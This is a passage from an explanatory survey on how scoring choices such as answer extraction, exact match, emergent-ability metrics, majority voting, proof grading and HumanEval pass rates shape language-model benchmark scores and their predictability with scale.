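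| Phrases such as "answer is", or a final equals sign, before falling back on the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The strict rule missed some answers that weren't directly after the marker. The third rule did worst because its patterns also matched intermediate steps in the arithmetic.

Flexible extraction rules aren't always more accurate than strict ones. *vSkipper* (2026), a study of language models that skip some of their layers to save time, compared a modified model with its original using the two GSM8K rules that come with a standard scoring program. The modified model scored 5.53 points lower than the original with flexible extraction but 5.31 points higher with strict extraction. The modified model often added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the flexible rule took 95 as the answer. The original model often left out the marker that the strict rule looks for, or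 put a dollar sign after it, so the strict rule found no usable answer in about a fifth of its responses.

Strict scoring can also exaggerate a real difference in ability when the format of a model's answers changes too. *zip2zip++* (2026) tested methods that shorten the token sequences a model processes. The unmodified model scored 37% with strict extraction and 75% with flexible extraction, while the earlier of two compressed versions scored 4% and 36%. Compression therefore reduced the flexible score by about half but the strict score by nearly nine tenths. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reported that one method's advantage over another under strict extraction disappeared under flexible extraction, where the two methods had 816 and 818 correct answers.

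Some developers choose a scoring rule after seeing how it affects particular models' scores. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, uses a looser GSM8K score because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. That may be fairer to those models, but scores from reports that use different rules shouldn't be plotted on the same curve.

### When learning the format looks like learning the task

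A strict score is the share of responses with the right answer multiplied by the share of those right answers that are in the required form. Both shares can increase with scale. Suppose three models of increasing size find the right answer to 30%, 40% and 50% of problems, and put 10%, 50% and 95% of those answers in the required form. Their strict scores are 3%, 20% and 47.5%. The largest model's strict score is almost 16 times the smallest model's, although its share of right answers is only two thirds higher.

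Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers a program can verify. The training used math problems, for which models often learn to put the final answer in a box, written as a LaTeX command. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, scores rose by 30.6 points after the training when the scoring program read only boxed answers. When Lyu's own program scored the same responses and also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain was 9.8 points. Two other publicly available programs gave a gain of 1.0 point and a loss of 1.8 points.

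Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, Lyu attributes 82% of the measured gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics to format. The share was 77% when other language models read a sample of the responses in place of the extraction program. This result doesn't seem to be universal, since format accounted for only about 2% of the gain in a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe. The original model in that pair already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to. These pairs compare models before and after training, not across scale, but the same confusion can arise whenever larger models follow the required format more reliably.

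### Why one wrong token matters so much

Suppose extraction works perfectly. Exact match can still make steady progress look sudden, because every token of the answer has to be right. The probability that a model produces the reference answer by sampling is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as for any stretch of text. If the answer has L tokens and each has the same probability p, the product is p^L. Here is what happens as p rises from 0.90 to 0.99 in equal steps:

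| p | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The score for a one-token answer rises 9 points over the whole range, while the score for a 20-token answer rises 70, more than half of them in the last step. At lower values of p, the score for the 20-token answer is close to zero. At p = 0.7 it is 0.0008, or about one correct answer in a test of 1,319 problems.

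The formula also shows how the score should change with compute. Taking logarithms gives −ln EM = L × (−ln p), which is the answer's length times its loss per token. If that loss follows a power law, A/C^α, then

−ln EM = L·A / C^α

This is the S-shaped curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to benchmark scores, with the constant A multiplied by the length. Suppose, as before, that α is about 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves the loss. Starting from p = 0.5, an eight-token answer does as follows:

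| Compute | p | Exact match, 8 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.3 |

Reaching a score of 0.50 or 0.71 takes 1,000 times as much compute with an eight-token answer as with a one-token answer. So if loss follows a power law, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic compute axis without making it steeper, and scores stay near zero over more of the range that researchers have measured.

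This limits how sharp a jump the formula can explain. If ten times the compute halves the loss, an item's score rises from q to √q, a gain of at most 0.25. The average score over a benchmark therefore can't rise by more than 25 points. If it rises by 60 points over a tenfold increase in compute, the loss on the answers must have more than halved, however long they are.

### Where the formula fails

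When a model samples its answer, the probability of an exact match is exactly the product of the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. It is unrealistic to assume that these probabilities are all equal, either within an answer or across a benchmark.

Some tokens in an answer are much harder to predict than others. A model that has begun to name the author of *Hamlet* with "William" will almost certainly continue with "Shakespeare". If only the first token is in doubt, exact match is about equal to that token's probability, and the answer's length hardly matters. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tested models by giving them the first token of the answer. Averaged over three sets of factual questions, exact match rose by 9.5 to 25.6 points, depending on the model. Part of that gain is trivial, since the first token gives away any one-token answer, but the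 models also did better on answers of two or more tokens.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few items. Suppose a model has p = 1 on half of a benchmark's items and p = 0.8 on the other half. Its average p is 0.9, so the formula predicts a score of 0.12 on 20-token answers. The actual score would be 0.51, because the model gets all of the first half right.

*SEER* (2025), a benchmark about finding expressions of emotion in texts, contains a useful test of this. As a baseline, models simply had to copy a text exactly. The second column below is token F1, which measures how many tokens the output and the reference share:

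| Model | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.730 | 0.962 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.832 | 0.943 |
| Phi 4 Mini 3.8B | 0.710 | 0.956 |

Llama and Phi show the expected effect, with each getting about 4% of tokens wrong but more than a quarter of texts. Qwen shares fewer tokens with the reference than Llama does, yet it copies more texts perfectly, presumably because its errors are concentrated in fewer texts. If F1 is used as the per-token accuracy p, the text length L would have to be about 8 tokens to fit Llama's results and about 3 to fit Qwen's, although both models were given the same texts to copy.

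With greedy decoding, p has to stand for the share of positions at which the correct token is the most probable one. If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 at each of 20 positions, sampling almost never produces the whole answer, but greedy decoding always does, because no other token can be more probable. The share can change abruptly when the correct token becomes more probable than a competing token, just as the choice between options can in ranked classification.

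### The dispute over emergent abilities

The dispute began with Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter model. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP.

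Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers could make a gradual accumulation of small improvements look like emergence. To check, they measured LaMDA's loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. On all six, the loss improved over the range where the usual score stayed flat, so the smaller models were making progress that didn't show up in the score. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the point where the score began to rise sharply, which suggests that something changed in the models there as well.

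*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a smooth fall in loss per token can look like a sudden jump if the metric is nonlinear or discontinuous, the test has too few items to measure small success rates, or researchers have tested too few large models. Its mathematical argument uses the p^L formula and assumes that loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters.

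"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly with model size. The same outputs were then scored by token edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the reference. For example, 1,234 + 5,678 is 6,912. If each digit is a token, the answer 6812 is at distance 1 and 1111 is at distance 3, while exact match gives both zero. Under the formula, the expected distance is about L(1 − p), where L is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability of getting each one right, so it falls linearly as p rises. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

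Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Repeated sampling can also detect low success rates. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but treating them as independent captured the general pattern for these sums.

However, a model that learns only how many digits a sum has, and roughly how large it is, will improve on edit distance without learning to carry. Steady improvement in edit distance therefore shows that the outputs changed gradually, but the ability to add may still have appeared suddenly.

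### Which metrics show jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then applied an existing emergence score across BIG-Bench. It divides the range of a model family's benchmark scores by the typical step from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Benchmark scores of 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 give an emergence score of 4. Scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.60 give 60, because most steps are tiny and one is much larger.

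At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this measure. Only 4 of the 39 appeared in a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

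The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metric had no effect. Rescoring the same outputs with a different metric is better evidence because it keeps the task and the model fixed.

The researchers also created jumps where nobody had reported any. For example, they trained small networks to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy improved smoothly with network size, but the score jumped when they gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. This shows that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, though not that it did so in any particular language model.

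Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write in their paper that previously claimed emergent abilities are likely a mirage, but that nothing in their work rules out real ones. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

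### Sharpening a jump and creating one

The argument has been hard to settle partly because "the jump comes from the metric" can mean three different things, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. It can mean that exact match sharpens a change that is already there, that exact match creates a jump where nothing in the model changes abruptly, or that a smoother metric would have let researchers forecast the result.

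Exact match mathematically exaggerates changes in accuracy per token, at least for answers with several uncertain tokens. Whether this creates the jump depends on the task. The GPT-3 arithmetic results support this explanation, but the elbow in LaMDA's loss counts against it. Wei and colleagues also rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words or similar meaning, and the jumps remained. This evidence is weaker because metrics that give partial credit aren't always smooth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in simulations that one such metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, also falls sharply when errors per token increase slightly.

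### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of scale. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes had about the same scores when they had the same loss. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the similar Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

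To rule out an effect of the metric, Du and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability started to improve only below the same threshold. The Brier score did improve above it, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that ignores the question gets an average Brier score of 1.5 by always giving option A a probability of 1, and 0.75 by giving every option 0.25. Lower scores are better, but only a score below 0.75 shows that a model is using the question.

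They apply the same argument to the LaMDA results. Assuming the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, they calculate that only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. If so, the smooth curve comes mostly from small models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and the ability still appears only at large scale.

This is a good objection to using the Brier score as proof that an ability grew gradually. We can learn much less from it about exact match, because Du and colleagues tested continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval, which are both multiple-choice. For GSM8K they used only exact match, so the need to get many tokens right at once could explain part of that threshold. If they scored the option letters on MMLU, as is common, the MMLU threshold may also partly reflect when a model learns the letter format, as in the results of Gu and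 colleagues.

The evidence for the value of 2.2 comes from the three large runs. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, but none scored clearly above chance on these four benchmarks. The value also depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so it doesn't apply to other model families.

### Jumps that depend on the random seed

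Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. Repeating each run with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, might change the curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size, each with a different random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers.

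At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Even with the same data and training settings, scores could therefore rise smoothly or jump suddenly as size increased, depending on the seed.

Suppose a successful run scores 0.90 and a failed one 0.02, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 0.20 to 0.37, 0.55 and 0.72. But a single run will most likely score 0.02 at each of the first two sizes and 0.90 at each of the last two. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump, but couldn't be sure at which size it would appear.

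Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match itself produced the two groups. For each problem, they measured the largest loss on any token of the correct answer. This is a natural continuous version of exact match, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If the largest loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every correct token has a probability above 0.5, so greedy decoding must get the whole answer right. The runs still fell into two groups under this measure.

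They found something similar in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models scored around 0%, well below chance, because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. A model three times as large consistently scored around chance or better at 10%. The smaller models trained at 10% also split into two groups in their loss on MMLU, but formed only one group in their loss on the training text.

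Much of this jump came from learning to answer in the required format, but the metric didn't create it, because some models had learned the format and others hadn't. The experiments don't show how often this happens in full-scale pretraining, because the addition models were tiny and resetting the last layers of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training it from scratch many times.

### Does a smoother metric give a forecast?

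Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe the improvement in edit distance as predictable, but they didn't fit a curve to the smaller GPT-3 models and test it on the largest. A smooth-looking curve through four model sizes is evidence that the curve fits those models, but not that it would predict the score of a larger one. Wei and colleagues also had a smoother measure, the loss, and concluded that it gave them no straightforward way to predict when the jump would come.

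As with the likelihoods of multiple-choice options, a developer who forecasts the smoother quantity still has to convert that forecast into a score. Suppose the developer predicts that p will be 0.97 on 20-token answers, and it turns out to be 0.96. The predicted exact-match score is 0.54 and the actual one is 0.44, so an error of one point in p becomes an error of ten points in the score. This calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, but the copying results show that two models with similar token scores can have quite different shares of perfect answers. The developer therefore also needs to know how errors cluster within items and whether the clustering changes with scale.

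Scores can't show where a loss threshold is if every available model is still above it, because those models all score at chance. Once some models have crossed the threshold, a developer can forecast the loss of the next training run and predict whether it will cross too. If success depends on the seed, even a perfect forecast would be a probability, such as a 60% chance of a score near 0.90 and a 40% chance of one near zero. Estimating that probability takes many runs at each size, which is affordable for small models but not for the largest ones.

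## How does grading a chain of reasoning affect the predictability of math scores?

A written solution to a math problem can be thousands of tokens long, so almost no solution would match a reference solution word for word. Chain-of-thought grading therefore usually checks only the final answer.

### Checking the final answer

GSM8K's answers are plain numbers, so comparing strings works fairly well once a program has extracted the final answer. The answers in MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, can also be fractions, intervals or matrices, and the same answer can be written in many ways. For example, 1/√2 and √2/2 are equal but don't match as strings. Scoring programs for MATH therefore extract the final answer, convert it into a symbolic expression and test whether it equals the reference answer. For newer sets of olympiad problems, researchers often use a second language model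 to check answers.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much a faulty checker can change scores. The company's public leaderboard used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems, and its checker read an answer only if it followed a set phrase. The checker also failed on many sets and matrices, and treated 0.333333 and 1/3 as different. When Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with a new checker, Math-Verify, scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but those of Qwen models more than doubled and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, which the old checker couldn't read.

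Grading errors that affect some models more than others can bend the curve of score against scale, or create a score gap between two model families that are equally good at math, just as strict extraction rules can.

Checker errors can also depend on the difficulty of the problem. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and scored five models on 4,181 of them. They used two language models as checkers, GPT-5 mini and the benchmark's original checker, Omni-Judge. The choice of checker changed which model came first. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another 3.9 points higher. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the checkers' disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases where the benchmark itself was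 at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal, such as a long sum in the reference answer and GPT-5's short formula for it.

Only the strongest models solve the hardest problems, so a checker that fails on those problems can make a scaling curve level off too early. A better checker nearly removes this source of error. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared a checker based on Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on 800 solutions to short-answer olympiad problems. The checker and the human graders disagreed on only nine.

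Some popular tests are also very small. One year of AIME, an American math competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging eight runs would reduce that to about 3.

### Many chains, one answer

Under exact match, the probability of success is the probability of one particular string. With written reasoning, it is a sum over all the chains the model might write:

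P(a | q) = Σ_z P(z | q) · P(a | q, z)

Here q is the question, a is the correct answer and z is a chain of reasoning. The first factor is the probability that the model writes that chain, and the second is the probability that it then gives the correct answer. There are far too many chains to list, but we can sort them into groups. These are invented figures for the pencil problem, where 7 boxes of 12 pencils minus 30 leaves 54:

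| Group of chains | Probability of the group | Share ending in 54 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 − 30, no slip | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.490 |
| 30 pencils fill 2.5 boxes, so 4.5 boxes are left, no slip | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| A slip that the model corrects | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| A slip that stays uncorrected | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.67 |

The model would score 0.67 on this problem, with only 0.49 of that coming from the usual route. The last group contributes a little because a second error sometimes cancels the first. For instance, the model might write that 7 times 12 is 82 and then that 82 minus 30 is 54.

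Language models solve math problems in a variety of ways. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) grouped correct solutions by method and found that 24% of the language models' solutions used methods that appeared in none of the human solutions. In geometry, for example, models often used coordinates or complex numbers. The likelihood of one reference solution is therefore only part of a model's total probability of solving a problem. Even so, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this likelihood closely tracks success rates on GSM8K.

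### How errors build up along a chain

If each of t steps succeeded with the same probability p and no error could be undone, a chain would succeed with probability p^t, just as in the exact-match formula. Corrections change this. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model notices and repairs an error with probability r. The probability of finishing without an unrepaired error is then

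(1 − e(1 − r))^t

With 50 steps and an error rate of 2%, this comes to 0.36 without repairs and 0.82 if the model repairs four out of five errors. So two models with the same error rate per step can have very different scores, and a forecast has to account for how both the error rate e and the repair rate r change with scale.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured how well models recover from an error. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued as if the text were its own. Here are some of the results on GSM8K:

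| Model | Parameters | Normal score | Score after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7 billion | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ Preview | 32 billion | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The normal scores differ by at most nine points, but the scores after an error range from 11% to 89%. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains and check them. QwQ recovered more often than the larger Qwen 2.5, so recovery depends on training as well as size. It can also depend on the style of the opening, since QwQ's score fell to 24.0% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues caution that inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. They also note that they didn't compare models of different sizes within one family.

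Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

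Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as they added errors. In models with over 200 billion parameters, the drop with an error-free history almost disappeared, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out reasoning before each answer, were equally accurate whatever the share of errors in the history.

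Repairs make long chains succeed more often than p^t predicts, while errors that lead to more errors make them succeed less often. Larger models in the running-total test kept going for more turns, but Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Their task also has only one route to the answer, so it can't show how much alternative routes help.

Wrong chains of reasoning that end in the right answer also complicate prediction. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found flaws such as skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts in solutions with correct answers, across models, benchmarks and sampling methods. Final-answer scores therefore include some credit for flawed reasoning, and the share of the score that comes from it may also change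 with scale.

### The size at which written reasoning helps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that prompting a model to reason in writing beat asking for the answer directly only in models trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP (roughly 100 billion parameters). Errors in individual steps may explain why. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems when it answers directly, and a written solution takes five steps. If each step is correct 60% of the time and the model never corrects its errors, it solves 8% by reasoning in writing. If each step is correct 80% of the time, it solves 33%.

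That threshold held for the models of the time. Command R7B, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 88% of GSM8K with written solutions, and Qwen3-8B solved 93% in Verma's tests of response length. Training on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions that often include checks and corrections, has helped small models in particular. As Silver and colleagues note, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters to check their own work, as R1 does.

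*Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which tests whether models correct errors in their own output, suggests that this training partly brings out an ability the models already have. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 11.7% without thinking mode and 84.3% with it, but adding the word "Wait" to the output raised accuracy to 86.8% without thinking mode. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% without thinking mode, so size alone didn't produce the behaviour.

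Written reasoning also makes a large difference at a fixed model size. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn when it had to answer directly. R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. A curve that relates math scores to pretraining compute therefore holds only for one way of training and prompting the models.

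### Majority voting brings back a threshold

Many developers sample several solutions to each problem and submit the most common final answer. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency. For N sampled answers a₁ to a_N, the submitted answer is

a* = argmax_a Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.45 and the most common wrong answer with probability 0.35, with the other 0.20 spread thinly over many answers. The table shows how often the vote picks the right answer, first in this case and then with the two probabilities swapped. Ties are broken at random.

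| Samples | Right answer 0.45, rival 0.35 | Right answer 0.35, rival 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 25 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |
| 400 | 99% | 1% |

The two cases differ by 10 points with one sample and by 98 points with 400. With 100 samples and the two answers nearly tied, each point added to the right answer's lead raises its chance of winning by about 4.5 points.

Voting therefore makes the score depend again on whether the right answer is more probable than the leading wrong answer, the comparison that makes ranked classification irregular. As a model improves, the right answer's probability may rise smoothly from 0.35 to 0.45 while the voted answer changes from almost always wrong to almost always right. As with multiple choice, the benchmark average will jump only if many problems cross the threshold together.

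*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting helped some language models judge proofs but not others. Taking the majority of five verdicts on whether a proof was correct, instead of a single verdict, raised the accuracy of Claude 4 Sonnet from 70.6% to 75.0% but lowered that of GPT-4.1 from 61.4% to 60.8%. With only two possible verdicts, voting helps on proofs that a model judges correctly more than half the time and hurts on those it judges correctly less than half the time, but it changes nothing on proofs where the model makes the same mistake every time.

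### Grading steps and whole proofs

Some researchers grade the reasoning as well as the answer, which removes the credit for flawed chains. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on 200 olympiad-level inequality problems. Each problem asks for a constant or for the relation between two expressions, so a program can check the answer. Four more checkers, based on language models, look for conclusions drawn from a few examples, gaps in the logic, improper rounding and miscalculations. A solution counts in the stricter score only if it passes all five checks:

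| Model | Correct final answer | Correct answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 40.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers, but o3 had the largest number of sound solutions. The test limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which probably lowered some of their scores. With a higher limit, o3's score for sound solutions levelled off at about 31%.

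Human graders have found smaller gaps between final-answer scores and proof scores. Dekoninck and colleagues gave models problems from recent competitions and had former olympiad contestants and finalists grade the solutions that reached the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. When a solution also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. The graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them judged, so disagreement between graders is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

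Luong and colleagues tested models on 400 problems with short answers and on 60 different problems that required proofs, which experts graded from 0 to 7 points. The proof columns show the share of available points:

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
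| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

R1 and o3 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 scored nearly twice as high as R1 on basic proofs and five times as high on advanced ones. Luong and colleagues also found o3 better than o4-mini at proofs, while Dekoninck and colleagues found it notably worse. One study asked for an answer with a full solution and the other for a proof, and only Luong and colleagues gave partial credit. A model's rank under one kind of proof grading may therefore not hold under another.

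Proof scores and answer scores are also only loosely related on research-level problems. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write problems that need a detailed proof and to add related questions with checkable answers. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51 on the 45 problems that had both.

Scores can still jump when graders give partial credit. Under the guideline that Luong and colleagues gave their graders, a correct proof earns 7 points, an almost correct one 6, a mostly wrong one with some relevant results 1, and anything else 0. Graders could give scores in between, but a model that progresses from mostly wrong proofs with some relevant results to almost correct ones can gain 5 of the 7 points at once.

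### Do step-graded scores follow scale?

A strict step-graded score is the final-answer score multiplied by the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. If that share stayed constant, the two scores would differ only by a constant factor. If it grew with scale, the step-graded score would start lower and rise proportionally faster.

Only Sheng and colleagues appear to have plotted both scores against model size. Final-answer accuracy improved steadily with the number of parameters, while the stricter score stayed nearly flat. They conclude that size alone isn't enough to remove errors in reasoning.

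This evidence is weak because most of the stricter scores are close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, differ by only one sound solution, six against five. At a score of 3% on 200 problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so even a doubling between two models would be hard to detect. A flat line near zero could therefore be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The step checkers also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels in 71% to 96% of cases depending on the type of flaw. Finally, the comparison mixes models with different training and doesn't test a forecast on a larger model.

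Other evidence conflicts on how the gap between answers and reasoning changes with model size. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the gap grew with size, possibly because larger models could give correct answers without reasoning. In its own tests, the gap shrank for the largest and best models. Both results could be right if models learn to produce more correct answers before they learn to justify them, but testing that would require models of many sizes with the same training.

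Such a test would also need a consistent grader. *QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, found that language models tend to grade flawed proofs more leniently than human experts do, and that the gap varies by area of mathematics. If larger models write more convincing flawed proofs, a lenient grader could make step-graded scores rise with scale even when the reasoning doesn't improve.

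## How well can scores from running code against tests be forecast?

A computer can check a program by running it, which avoids many of the difficulties of grading written reasoning. OpenAI used pass rates in one of the best-known forecasts of a model's abilities, its forecast for GPT-4. That forecast covered selected problems and predicted a different quantity from the usual benchmark score. Faulty or leaked tests can also change how scores rise with scale.

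### How HumanEval scores a program

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test OpenAI's Codex models. They wrote the problems by hand because the models had trained on much of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many other problems. For each problem, the model receives a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a docstring, a short description that often includes examples. The model writes the rest of the function. A scoring program then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, in an isolated environment (a sandbox) that limits the damage bad code can do. The function counts as correct only if it passes every test.

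One of the easier problems is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The reference solution does this in one line. A loop would also pass the tests, but exact match would reject it.

Looser comparisons of the text don't solve this. Chen and colleagues compared Codex's programs with the reference solutions using BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. Edit distance gave a useful smooth measure for arithmetic, but similarity to a reference is a poor guide to whether code works. Another option is to give credit for each test passed, though this also rewards programs that don't work. The developers of APPS, an earlier set of programming problems, reported this measure because very few programs passed every test.

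A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so each problem has its own probability of success. For the 12-billion-parameter Codex model, this probability was 0.9 on the list problem, 0.17 on summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on decoding a scrambled string. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate such probabilities. The average of these probabilities over all problems is pass@1, the expected score with one attempt per problem. A model's probability of solving a problem can improve gradually, whereas a single greedy answer is either right or wrong.

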